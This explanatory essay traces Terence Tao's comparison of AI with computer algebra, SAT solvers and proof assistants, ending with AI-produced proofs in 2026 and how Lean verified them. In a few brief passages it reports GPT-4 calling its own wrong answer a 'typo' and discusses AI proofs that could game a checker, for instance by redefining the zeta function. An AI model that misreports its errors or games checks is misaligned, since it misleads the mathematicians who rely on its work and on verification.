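# Computer algebra and proof assistants as Terence Tao's precedent for AI in mathematics

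## How did computer algebra, SAT solvers and proof assistants change mathematical research?

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, has often compared artificial intelligence (AI) with three older kinds of mathematical software: computer algebra systems, SAT solvers and proof assistants. In *Machine assisted proof*, Tao (2024) places them all in a history of calculating aids that runs from the abacus through Napier's logarithm tables to ChatGPT.

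A computer algebra system rewrites formulas, a SAT solver searches through combinations of true and false values, and a proof assistant checks an argument that somebody has already written. These older tools also differ in how much a mathematician has to take on trust.

### Computer algebra

A computer algebra system, such as Mathematica, Maple or Magma, manipulates formulas exactly, where a calculator would return a decimal. If a user asks it to factor x⁴ + 4, it returns (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2). Anyone can check this by multiplying the factors, or spot-check it at x = 3, where x⁴ + 4 is 85 and the factors are 17 and 5. Most real uses are harder to check, because the system returns a formula without an argument for it. The user relies on the algorithm's reputation, or on a second calculation that agrees with the first.

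The French astronomer Charles Delaunay spent about twenty years working out by hand, in letters instead of numbers, formulas for the Moon's position under the pull of the Earth and the Sun. He published them in two volumes in 1860 and 1867. A century later, in an early use of computer algebra, three researchers at Boeing solved the same problem by a different method, and *Analytical Lunar Ephemeris* (Deprit, Henrard and Rom, 1971) compared the results term by term. Of the 460 trigonometric terms in Delaunay's formula for the Moon's longitude, 38 contained mistakes, which required 49 corrections. In the formula for latitude, 35 of 423 terms needed 45 corrections. The formula for the parallax, which gives the Moon's distance, contained no errors.

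Some of the slips were ordinary. In the formula for the drift of the Moon's node (the point where its orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit), one fraction had the numerator 23 instead of 33. Deprit and colleagues suspected an addition error earlier in the work. The astronomer E. W. Brown had already found errors in this formula in 1897, but at least one of his corrections was wrong. He proposed changing Delaunay's numerator of 73,423 to 73,413, whereas the program gave 72,873.

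The Boeing team compared their program's results with Delaunay's to test the program, not to correct him. The disagreements were evidence of errors in his hand calculation only because agreement on several hundred terms had made a fault in the program unlikely. Mathematicians today reason the same way when they compare a Maple result with one from another system.

Rounding is a further source of error in calculations with decimals. Interval arithmetic handles it by replacing each number with a pair of bounds guaranteed to enclose it, but runs about eight times slower. The number theorist Harald Helfgott gave that figure in Davenport, Poonen and colleagues (2018), *Machine-Assisted Proofs ICM 2018 Panel*, the report of a discussion at the International Congress of Mathematicians. His proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number from 7 upwards is a sum of three primes, divides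 the work between hand analysis and computation in a typical way. Analysis by hand, which took almost all the effort, settled every odd number above 10²⁷. Computers had already confirmed that every even number from 4 up to 4 × 10¹⁸ is a sum of two primes. To cover the remaining odd numbers, Helfgott and David Platt computed a sequence of primes with gaps smaller than 4 × 10¹⁸. Subtracting a suitable prime in the sequence from any of those odd numbers leaves an even number within the confirmed range.

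### SAT solvers

A SAT solver takes a list of constraints, each of the form "at least one of these statements holds", and decides whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies them all. It prints such an assignment if one exists; otherwise, a modern solver can print a proof that none exists, which a separate program can check.

Tao's example is the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4, 5. Ronald Graham had offered 100 dollars for settling whether all the positive whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no triple has a single colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that this is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7824 but not for the numbers from 1 to 7825.

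The translation into constraints is short. Each number i gets a variable xᵢ, true for red and false for blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 then gives two constraints:

- x₃ or x₄ or x₅ (the three are not all blue)
- not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅ (the three are not all red)

The numbers up to 7825 contain 9,472 Pythagorean triples, which give 18,944 constraints. There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ colourings, so nobody could try them one by one. Instead, the solver works out which colours its earlier choices force. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue. If 12 is also blue, 13 must be red, because 5, 12, 13 is another triple. When the forced colours produce a contradiction, the solver backs up and adds a new constraint that rules out the combination of colours that caused it.

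Even so, preparing this "automatic" proof took a good deal of human skill. A number that occurs in only one triple can always take whatever colour that triple requires, so Heule and colleagues deleted such triples repeatedly until 14,672 constraints remained. Red and blue are interchangeable, so they fixed the colour of 2520, the number that occurs in the most triples. Then they split the problem into a million cases and ran them on 800 processor cores for about two days, using some 35,000 hours of processor time. They had first estimated 300,000 hours, and reduced this by hand-tuning the rule that chooses where to split.

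Anybody can check the colouring of 1 to 7824 in a second. The claim about 7825 is harder to accept, because a solver that reports that no colouring exists might have a bug. The team therefore had the solver record its reasoning as a long list of added constraints. To verify most constraints, a checking program assumes the new constraint is false and follows the forced choices until it reaches a contradiction. A slightly broader rule covers steps such as fixing the colour of 2520, which can discard valid colourings but always leave at least one if any exist. The list ends with a constraint that nothing can satisfy. A sceptic has to trust only the checker and the 19 lines of code that wrote out the triples, not the solver.

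This record came to almost 200 terabytes, which ordinary compression reduced to 14. The team published a 68-gigabyte file. Tao calls it a compressed version of the proof, though it is closer to a recipe for regenerating the proof. It lists the cases, from which a solver needs about 13,000 processor hours to produce the proof again. Checking the proof takes another 16,000 hours.

The colouring fails at 7825, which would have to be both blue and red. If 2520 is red, every valid colouring of 1 to 7824 makes 5180 and 5865 red, and since 5180² + 5865² = 7825², the number 7825 has to be blue. Every such colouring also makes 625 and 7800 blue, and since 625² + 7800² = 7825², the number 7825 has to be red. Nobody has an explanation shorter than the computation for why those four numbers have these colours. Heule and colleagues described proofs of this kind, from a human point of view, as "a giant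 heap of random information", and left open whether a readable one exists.

A SAT solver can settle only finite questions, and a problem that Tao solved illustrates this limit. Paul Erdős had asked whether an infinite sequence of +1s and −1s could keep all its running totals within some fixed bound, whether one adds up every term, every second term, every third term, and so on. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a SAT solver to show that a bound of 2 fails for every sequence of 1,161 terms. Their result left larger bounds open, and Tao ruled them all out the following year with a conventional proof.

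### Proof assistants

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle, is a programming language for writing proofs. The user writes a statement and its proof as code, which compiles only if every step is valid. Otherwise, an error message marks the step that does not follow. Mathematicians call this translation into code formalization. The reliability of the check depends on one part of the program, which its developers deliberately keep small. The formal statement may also not express exactly what its author meant, and only a human reader can judge that.

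Formalizing a proof is slow because even obvious steps must be justified. In one of Tao's examples, the user must specify whether a and b are natural, real or complex numbers before Lean can interpret aᵇ, since the meaning of 0⁰ depends on the answer. In another, three sets can be multiplied together in two groupings that mathematicians treat as the same object, but a formal proof may have to establish that they match. This strictness also exposes gaps in other software. When Frédéric Chyzak and colleagues rebuilt in Coq a Maple calculation behind Roger Apéry's proof that 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … is irrational, they had to supply conditions that Maple had ignored, such as that a denominator is never zero.

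Four projects give a sense of how the effort required has changed. The oldest theorem among them is the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to 1,834 configurations. A program checked one required property of each. The other property took hundreds of pages of microfiche, which Haken's daughter Dorothea Blostein verified by hand. The pages contained several errors, all fixable. In the 1990s another team reduced the list to 633 configurations and did all the checking by computer. Benjamin Werner and Georges Gonthier formalized the theorem in Coq in 2005, 29 years after the original proof.

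Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal balls, in 1998. Their proof also relied on heavy computation, and the referees never fully certified it. Davenport and colleagues quote *Mathematical Reviews*: "Nobody has managed to check all the details of the proof so far". Hales responded in 2003 with Flyspeck, a project to formalize the whole argument. He expected it to take twenty years, but he and 21 collaborators finished in eleven.

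Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved in a new field called condensed mathematics. The resulting project, the liquid tensor experiment, took eighteen months. The written proof was only ten pages long but relied on an enormous amount of background. According to SLMath's *The Promise of Computer-Assisted Mathematics* (2023), nobody had yet coded the foundations of the field into Lean, so volunteers had to do that before starting on the theorem.

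In late 2023, Tao, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners proved Marton's conjecture, which concerns sets whose elements have unusually few distinct sums. Tao then led an effort to formalize the 33-page proof in Lean, which about 20 people completed in three weeks.

Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture took eleven years, and formalizing the proof of Marton's conjecture took three weeks. Part of that difference reflects real progress, because each project leaves behind a library of basic results for the next one. But the theorems are not comparable. Tao notes that the proof of Marton's conjecture was largely self-contained, while the Kepler proof was famously complicated. When he wrote, Kevin Buzzard was beginning to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem and expected it to take at least five years. A better measure would hold the theorem fixed. Tao uses the "de Bruijn factor", by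 which he means how many times harder it is to write a correct formal proof than a correct informal one. In June 2024 he estimated, without measuring it, that the factor was about 20 and falling.

Formalization often turns up small mistakes and occasionally shows that an assumption was unnecessary. It also makes larger collaborations possible. Tao says a traditional collaboration rarely has more than about five authors, partly because each must be able to vouch for the others' work. If Lean checks the work instead, strangers can contribute pieces. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) reports that at a panel in November 2014, Tao predicted projects with hundreds of participants and papers that a computer would check, and that the other speakers were incredulous.

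### The Equational Theories Project

Tao began a trial of the idea in September 2024, using magmas as the subject. A magma is a set with one operation that combines any two elements into a third, with no further rules. One can impose laws, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and ask which laws imply which others. For example, commutativity does not imply associativity. Averaging two numbers is commutative, but averaging 0 with 0 and the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1.

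There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, which gives 22,028,942 questions of whether one law implies another. By 14 April 2025 the participants had answered all of them, with proofs in Lean. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025), a report with 34 authors including Tao, describes which people and tools did the work.

Conventional automated theorem provers such as Vampire and Prover9, which predate the current wave of AI, did a large share of the work. They take a set of axioms and a conjecture, assume that the conjecture is false, and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction. About 37 percent of the implications, over eight million, were true, but only 10,657 needed a direct proof. The rest followed by chaining implications or by reversing the order of the operation. With default settings, Prover9 can derive all the consequences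 of nearly any one of the laws within a second. Because provers can have bugs, the participants translated the provers' output into Lean proofs rather than accepting it as it was.

False implications were harder to settle. Each needed a counterexample. Computer searches through small multiplication tables found a great many, but perhaps two dozen cases needed delicate constructions that people had to invent. The hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

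Large language models contributed little to the project. A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. It produces answers, including proofs and code, by predicting one word after another, but nothing in this procedure guarantees that they are true. Tao's 2024 survey describes an exchange in which GPT-4 gave 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 as 120, then worked step by step to the correct answer, 92, and called the first answer a typo. Some participants had hoped that such models would write many of the proofs. Bolan and colleagues report that the models mainly helped with code for the project's web pages and completed lines of Lean, though ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every implication from a single law. On most of the hard cases, the models suggested nothing that the participants could not already propose. These results are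 for publicly available models in 2024 and early 2025, when older automation was still far ahead on a problem that suited it.

The report also says that the participants developed some sophisticated theory for one law, then found finite counterexamples that made it unnecessary. Had they found the counterexamples first, they would never have found the theory. They suspect that using the provers early kept them from finding other interesting arguments in the same way.

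### How gradual was the change?

Calling this history gradual is a claim about how many research mathematicians used each tool and when, and the evidence for it is thin. Marshall (2011) draws on a 2008 survey of mathematicians in the United States, Britain and Hungary, but the survey covered computer algebra in university teaching. *Friend or Foe?*, a 2009 study, examined how nine mathematicians worked on their research. The researchers had expected computer algebra to be central to that work, but found that it played a minor role. One reason was that the mathematicians needed to see how the software had reached a result before they could explain it. Nine people are too few to represent the profession, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a tool changed research as soon as it went on sale.

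At the 2018 International Congress of Mathematicians in Rio de Janeiro, Bjorn Poonen said that almost all mathematics journals now published papers that depended on machine computation, and James Maynard said that he used computation daily to guide his proofs and intuition. More than forty years after Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof, they were also still asking basic questions. Poonen wondered what a journal should do when the referee is not qualified to check the code, or when the software is proprietary and nobody can inspect its algorithms. Maynard admitted that some of the computations in his own published proofs were not rigorous and were very hard to referee.

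This evidence does not measure adoption of any of the three tools over time, so the case for calling the change "gradual" rests on milestones spread over decades. On a single problem, though, the change could be abrupt. Graham's question had been open for more than twenty years before two days of computing settled it. Poonen told the panel that a colleague, Andrew Sutherland, had rented 580,000 processor cores and finished a 300-core-year calculation in eight hours for about 20,000 dollars. In Sutherland's experience, a tenfold increase in computer speed does not really change how one does research, but a ten-thousandfold increase does.

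## What did Tao infer from these tools about AI?

In June 2023, Tao warned against predicting the effects of AI from earlier software. He wrote in *Embracing change and resetting expectations* (Tao, 2023) that decades of computing had taught people to expect that programs give reliable results but need carefully formatted input, that programs from different makers rarely work well together, and that people make all the important decisions.

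GPT-4, then three months old, did not fit this pattern. It could handle vague questions and messy text. Tao could give it the first pages of a new mathematics paper and get half a dozen questions that an expert at a talk on the paper might ask. It also wrote nonsensical mathematics that looked right. The stylistic signs by which Tao usually recognised a hopeless argument were little use, so he could judge its arguments only by reading them line by line.

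Tao concluded that "our usual technology paradigms" would not be an adequate guide to what was coming. In the same essay he forecast that "2026-level AI", if used properly and connected to proof checkers, internet search and computer algebra, would be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research and many other fields. In a comment on his blog that month, he wrote that GPT-4 was not yet "a genuinely competent collaborator" but might become one as the technology improved and people joined it to other tools. So although he warned against relying on precedent, he was counting on the older tools to supply the reliability that GPT-4 lacked.

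### 2024: a valuable assistant

A year later Tao built a survey around that idea. *Machine assisted proof*, written in June 2024 and published in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in January 2025, treats AI as the latest in a long series of aids. Legendre and Gauss used tables compiled by human computers to guess the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number. A century and a half later, Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer found their conjecture about elliptic curves in data from early electronic computers.

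Tao's AI example follows the same pattern. In 2021, Davies, Juhász, Lackenby and Tomasev trained a neural network on a database of nearly two million knots, plus a million random ones. The network learned to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from about two dozen geometric measurements, but nobody could see how. The team then tested which measurements affected the prediction and found that only three mattered much. They guessed a formula from plots of those three, but further calculations disproved it. They then corrected the formula and proved it themselves.

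Cases like this led Tao to expect AI to be "a valuable assistant" that would suggest ideas, catch errors and do routine calculations and literature searches. He dismissed the idea of an AI that solves complex problems on its own as a "science-fiction conception", but he was writing about the near future and did not claim the limit was permanent.

Tao's own trials of GPT-4 had produced modest results. When he asked how to prove a certain identity, it gave some generic advice and listed several approaches he had already considered, along with one he had overlooked, which worked. He thought the list would have been of little use to a beginner, who could not have told which suggestion was good. In September 2024 he compared a newer OpenAI model to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". In an interview with *The Atlantic* the next month, reprinted in UCLA Faculty Association's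 *Tao on AI* (2024), he looked forward to "industrial-scale mathematics", in which different people would specialise in different steps and chatbots would serve as "glue" between the mathematicians and the proof assistants.

Some readers thought this too cautious. Silicon Reckoner's *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*, a critique by a fellow mathematician, collects their reactions. One called the article out of date before January had begun. Christian Szegedy, an AI researcher at xAI who expected a superhuman AI mathematician by 2026, had come away from a long talk with Tao thinking that Tao was out of touch with what was about to happen. The critic objected instead that Tao had written of what would become possible "as technology advances", as if nobody directed those advances, when technology companies and their investors were deciding what to build.

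### March 2026: "we moved on"

In February 2026, Tao's abstract for his talk *Machine assistance and the future of research mathematics* still described language models and proof assistants together as "machine-assisted" ways of doing mathematics. He made the comparison with older tools most fully a month later in *Terence Tao*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel released on the Dwarkesh Podcast on 20 March.

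Patel asked when AI would do frontier mathematics at least as well as the best human mathematicians. Tao doubted that this was the right question. Nineteenth-century mathematicians spent much of their time solving differential equations by hand, often for physicists. Mathematica can now do this in minutes, but mathematicians "moved on," Tao said, to different types of problems. He gave two parallels. "Computer" was once the name of a job, held by people who calculated tables of logarithms and lists of primes, until machines took over the work. Sequencing the genome of a single organism used to take an entire PhD, and a laboratory will now do it for about $1,000. Genetics did not end, and geneticists might now study a whole ecosystem instead of one organism.

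Tao expected that within a decade AI would do much of what mathematicians spend their time on and put in their papers. He said they would then find that this had not been the most important part of their work.

The comparison combines four claims: AI takes over tasks rather than hard problems, checkers can catch its errors, change is slow enough to adapt to, and mathematicians move to other work. Any one of them could be false even if the others were true. Tao never listed the four together, and he supported some much more firmly than others.

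### Tasks, not hard problems

Tao's own habits fitted this claim. He told Patel that his papers now contained more code, more pictures and deeper literature searches, and that writing such a paper without AI would take him about five times as long. But he would not have written such a paper without AI. A plainer paper of the kind he wrote in 2020 would still take him almost as long, even with AI, because he worked out the hardest part with pen and paper. He said AI had made his papers "richer and broader", but not necessarily deeper.

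Earlier in March, at a conference at UCLA, he had called current models "ready for primetime" because AI now "saves more time than it wastes". Chris Nicholson (2026), in *Terence Tao*, reported the remark on a forum run by OpenAI, which sells AI models, but he also reported that Tao found them useful as assistants and not as peers. Tao told Patel that when the standard methods have all failed, following an AI's suggestions for filling the gap often "wastes more time than it saves". The two remarks concern different stages of the work. AI saved him time on searching, plotting and trying out known methods, but often wasted it once a proof needed a new idea.

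Tao also drew on evidence from outside his own work, from the problems that Paul Erdős left behind, which mathematicians track on a shared website. Of some 1,100 problems, people had solved about 50 with the help of AI, and about 600 were still open. For about a month, AI models had solved some of the problems with no human help, but then those solutions stopped. Tao knew of three attempts to run the best models on every problem on the site. They produced minor observations and a few solutions already in the literature, but no new proof by AI alone. Nearly all of the 50 were problems that hardly anybody had worked on, and a typical solution combined an obscure technique with a known result.

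Tao said that in systematic tests, an AI tool solved a given problem only 1 or 2 percent of the time. At that rate, one pass through 600 problems would produce 6 to 12 solutions, and anyone who heard only about those would badly overrate the tool. He expected the same effect with the most famous problems in mathematics. An AI might solve one of them by luck, using an approach everyone had missed. People would then try it on their own favourite problems and see the same 1 or 2 percent success rate.

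Tao compared the open problems to cliffs of unknown height in the dark, and the AI tools to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person. The machines soon reached the top of all the low cliffs, but they could not get partway up a higher one, hold on, and start again from there. Mathematicians usually work by accumulating partial results, and Tao had not seen AI do this.

These figures describe the models of early 2026. They don't show how quickly the models were improving, and Tao himself expected the next big improvement to bring a few more problems within reach. Soon afterwards, in April, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196, on sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another (Daily Maverick, 2026). People had seriously tried this problem, unlike most of the earlier 50. According to Nature, they had always begun by translating it into probability. GPT worked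 with the problem as Erdős had stated it, and Tao said that its solution implicitly established a link between numbers and probability. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who had not been impressed by earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, called this one "reasonably interesting".

### Errors that checkers can catch

A success rate of 1 or 2 percent is less of a drawback if a computer can discard the failures, because only one attempt has to succeed. Tao had described a way to do this in 2024, in which a language model writes its proof in a language such as Lean and, if the code does not compile, tries again using the error message.

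The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math* quotes Tao's rule of thumb that the amount of AI one can usefully employ before the result turns to slop is roughly proportional to how strictly one checks the results. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) state a similar rule in terms from computer security. They consider AI fairly safe on the "red team", which looks for errors in people's work, but think nobody should trust it on the "blue team", which produces new work, further than people or proof assistants can check.

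Checking proofs had also become faster. By March 2026, Klowden and Tao estimated that formalizing a proof took five to ten times as long as writing it, compared with the de Bruijn factor of about 20 that Tao had given in 2024. He saw no fundamental obstacle to getting the factor below one, at which point writing a correct proof for Lean would be easier than writing one for a colleague.

However, Lean cannot catch a mistranslated statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. As Klowden and Tao point out, this assumes that the natural numbers start at 1. If they start at 0, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and an AI could produce a formally valid proof that the theorem is false. Any mathematician would notice that slip, but a similar mismatch in an unfamiliar definition would be much harder to spot.

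Klowden and Tao also worried about "odorless" proofs. Experienced mathematicians get an early impression of an argument, its "smell", partly from whether it explains why the result is true. An AI trained only to satisfy a checker could write proofs that pass every test but teach the reader very little. Lean also can't show whether a result was worth proving. Tao told Patel that generating ideas with AI now took almost no effort, that journals were reporting a large number of AI-generated submissions, and that the bottleneck in science was now identifying the good ideas.

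Patel also reminded Tao of his 2023 forecast, and Tao said he was "pretty pleased" with it. Whether the forecast was right depends on how broadly one reads "used properly". On small tasks, Tao and the AI found errors in each other's work about equally often. That is a respectable record for a co-author, but most mathematicians don't need to check their co-authors' work in Lean.

### Time to adapt

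Tao gave less support to this claim than to any of the others. Klowden and Tao offered one precedent. The computer proofs of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture were controversial at first, but mathematicians eventually agreed on ways to trust such work. Authors now publish code that others can rerun, isolate the computed parts in clearly stated lemmas, and check the output independently. Klowden and Tao expected "similar evolutions" with AI.

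However, the earlier adjustment had taken decades, and they did not promise that there would be as much time to adjust to AI. They wrote that a society can debate a technology before adopting it only if the technology develops slowly enough, as stem cell research did, and that AI was already in wide use. They warned that striking new advances might make what they said outdated.

In mid-March, Tao posted a different comparison on Mastodon, likening AI and formalization to the arrival of the car in cities built for pedestrians and horses. Cars were faster than anything before them, but they clogged the narrow streets. Cities then built roads and freeways for them, which brought sprawl and congestion and ruined neighbourhoods where people had once been able to walk. People were slow to realise that faster cars would not solve these problems and that cities needed planning and traffic rules.

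The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* summarises the rest of the thread and explains that the narrow streets stand for journals, conferences, citations and mentoring. A person who works slowly towards a proof becomes an expert, notices new questions and leaves a record of instructive dead ends. An AI can go straight from the hypothesis to the result, but then all of that is lost. Tao therefore proposed separate roads for the machines, which might include large sets of problems whose solutions a proof assistant checks, or libraries of rough machine-made proofs for people to refine.

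In this comparison, people adapt, but late and after avoidable damage. Tao told Patel that the world had become very unpredictable and that he would have preferred a "boring, quiet era" in which things stayed much as they had been ten or twenty years earlier. These remarks conflict with calling him a gradualist on the basis of the Mathematica example.

### Other work to move to

Tao suggested several things mathematicians might do next. In 2024 he pointed out that papers on differential equations usually study one or two equations at a time. If a mathematician worked out the argument for one, AI tools might adapt it to hundreds of others, with the mathematician helping only where the extension was not routine. He told Patel that mathematicians could begin to run experiments, for instance testing two methods on a thousand problems to see which works better. He also imagined a profession of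 people who take an enormous Lean proof, remove parts to find out which ones matter, and look for something more elegant.

Tao thought the partnership between mathematicians and AI would last because AI was good at breadth and human experts at depth. He said "hybrid human plus AIs" would dominate mathematics "for a lot longer", but gave no date for when that would end. He thought a satisfactory replacement for mathematicians would need further breakthroughs, whose timing would depend partly on chance.

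Klowden and Tao add the example of chess, which is thriving even though no grandmaster has been able to beat the best programs for decades. Players now train with those programs. But they also think the history of mathematical tools might not be a reliable guide to AI, because earlier technologies mostly affected "secondary aspects" of the profession, such as how people communicated their results, while AI can automate large parts of creating the results. Mathematica solved the equation, but the mathematician still had to decide what to prove and then prove it. If AI can also do the proving, mathematicians' past success in finding other work is weaker evidence that they will find it again.

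It is also too convenient to say, after each advance, that the part a machine took over was not the most important part, because no advance could ever count against that claim. Klowden and Tao recognise this danger. They recall that people stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence once computers excelled at it, and they warn against a "god of the gaps" attitude, in which the list of special human abilities gets shorter every year.

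The history of human computers is reassuring about mathematics, but less so about the people who did the computing. *Silicon Reckoner* questions Tao's hope that large projects would open research to people without advanced training, warning that dividing up the work can also leave most of them with the dull part. It gives the example of Gaspard de Prony, who organised the calculation of logarithm tables as a pyramid with a mass of workers at the bottom, and marvelled that those with the most limited intelligence made the fewest errors.

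Others besides Tao have compared AI with older tools. In December 2021, *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* placed AI in a line of tools running from Gauss's tables of primes through computer-generated data, but conceded that AI had not yet earned a similar place. In *Math in the Age of AI*, the mathematical physicist Urs Schreiber instead compares AI with the steam engine, which ruined people who cared about horses and helped those who cared about transport, and with the pocket calculator, which freed people from mental arithmetic for more satisfying work. The number theorist Ken Ono, who now trains AI systems, said in Physics Today's *Q&A* that the computer should not replace scientists but might replace much of the "heavy lift" that was routine to them anyway.

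In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Akshay Venkatesh expects a deeper change. He argues that mechanical reasoning will alter what mathematics is, as well as how people do it, and that mathematicians will have to renegotiate the subject among themselves and with society. If he is right, mathematicians will have to agree on what their remaining work is before they can hand over some tasks and carry on with the rest.

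## What changed when AI systems began to produce complete proofs?

In March 2026, Tao observed that nearly all the Erdős problems solved with AI were problems hardly anybody had worked on. But between May and November, AI systems settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, including the most famous problem in number theory.

In May, AI found a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made about 80 years earlier. Kevin Buzzard (2026), in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, recalls that he first asked whether anyone had formalized it in Lean. Nobody had, so at first human readers had to check it. In July, another AI counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1884 and concerns when polynomial formulas can be reversed by other polynomial formulas. The counterexample is a few lines long, and Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics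 and AI*, points out that anyone can check it. The results that autumn were mostly long proofs, which are much harder to check.

### Navier–Stokes, 8 September

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of a fluid such as water. One of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its internal language model had proved blow-up for a fluid with an outside force acting on it. The model could therefore choose the force as well as the starting flow. The wording of the prize problem allows this, but blow-up without a force would be a stronger result.

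Tristan Buckmaster had just announced a related result, found with Levent Alpöge. They had proved blow-up, also with a force, for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Guillen (2026) reports in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that Buckmaster also accused OpenAI of serious misconduct. The news site Futurism described this as an accusation of stealing his work. Buckmaster gave considerable credit for the ideas behind the construction to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Guillen sees this reliance on their ideas as support for the view that language models are best understood as a way of using what other people have already worked out.

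OpenAI released a Lean proof along with its paper, but an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one (summarised in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The theorem has a machine-checked proof, but Lean has not checked the written argument.

### Over 700 papers, 6 October

Four weeks later, OpenAI released more than 700 research papers. Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, counts 372 major problems that they claim to solve, and Quanta Magazine counted 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Goldberg describes a type of prompt that could by then solve some real research problems. It stated the problem, perhaps suggested earlier work to build on, and told the model to keep trying, check its results, and deliver a Lean proof and a paper.

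In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Calegari (2026) says the papers contain "some tremendous ideas". But he calls them "atrociously written", complains that they violate the profession's standards for crediting earlier work, and says that some are wrong.

Weeks later, it was still unclear how many of the proofs were wrong. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs OpenAI had supplied and checking that they were internally consistent. This does not establish that each proof solves the problem named in its title. In mid-November, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet checked this for many of the results.

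### The Riemann hypothesis, 20 November

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum has no finite value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann thought it very probable that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

The zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is about 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error at any large number x is at most about √x times the logarithm of x. The generalized Riemann hypothesis is the same claim about a family of related functions, which track, for example, how many primes end in 3.

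Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of both on 20 November that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no paper.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the note, including Alpöge's account of who did what. The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the hypothesis that mathematicians had already proved, in which curves over finite number systems replace the whole numbers. Stepanov's method bounds the number of points on such a curve. It constructs a function that is zero m times over at every point, as (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2. If the function has at most d zeros, counting repetitions, the curve has at most d/m points.

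Mathematicians check whether a zero is repeated by taking derivatives, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge knew of two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards the corresponding setting for the whole numbers. There, a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, could take the place of the repeated zeros. Claude then made dozens of suggestions that astonished Alpöge, who wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". He singles out its proposal to use a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X.

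His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result connected with Stepanov's method, to 16 November. He describes doing a real share of the work himself, but this is one participant's account and his employer sells Claude, so it is weak evidence for exactly how he and Claude divided the work.

Alpöge said he had not posted a paper because the written version was more than 250,000 pages long and it would be wrong to post such an "unreadable travesty". Three days later he said the number was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the true length at about 60,000 pages. Imperatrice (2026), in *« C'était une blague »*, reports that Alpöge also admitted his code was full of junk but stood by the proof.

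### What did Lean establish?

The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. Volunteers from these communities had worked through four questions Buzzard had published eight days earlier to ask of any AI-produced Lean proof.

Buzzard's first question, which only people can answer, is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Mathlib already had a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described in March of the previous year, so nobody could have written it to suit this proof. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because Lean requires every function to have a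 value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined. Specialists in Lean and number theory had examined the definition with such details in mind.

The next question is simply whether the code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it on their own machines and got the same result.

A file that compiles might still prove a different theorem from the one intended. Its author could redefine the zeta function so that the theorem became trivial. The volunteers therefore wrote the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that this was the statement Alpöge had proved, so nobody has to read the definitions inside the 17 million lines. Even if Claude introduced a strange object halfway through, that object could not change the meaning of a theorem stated entirely in Mathlib's terms.

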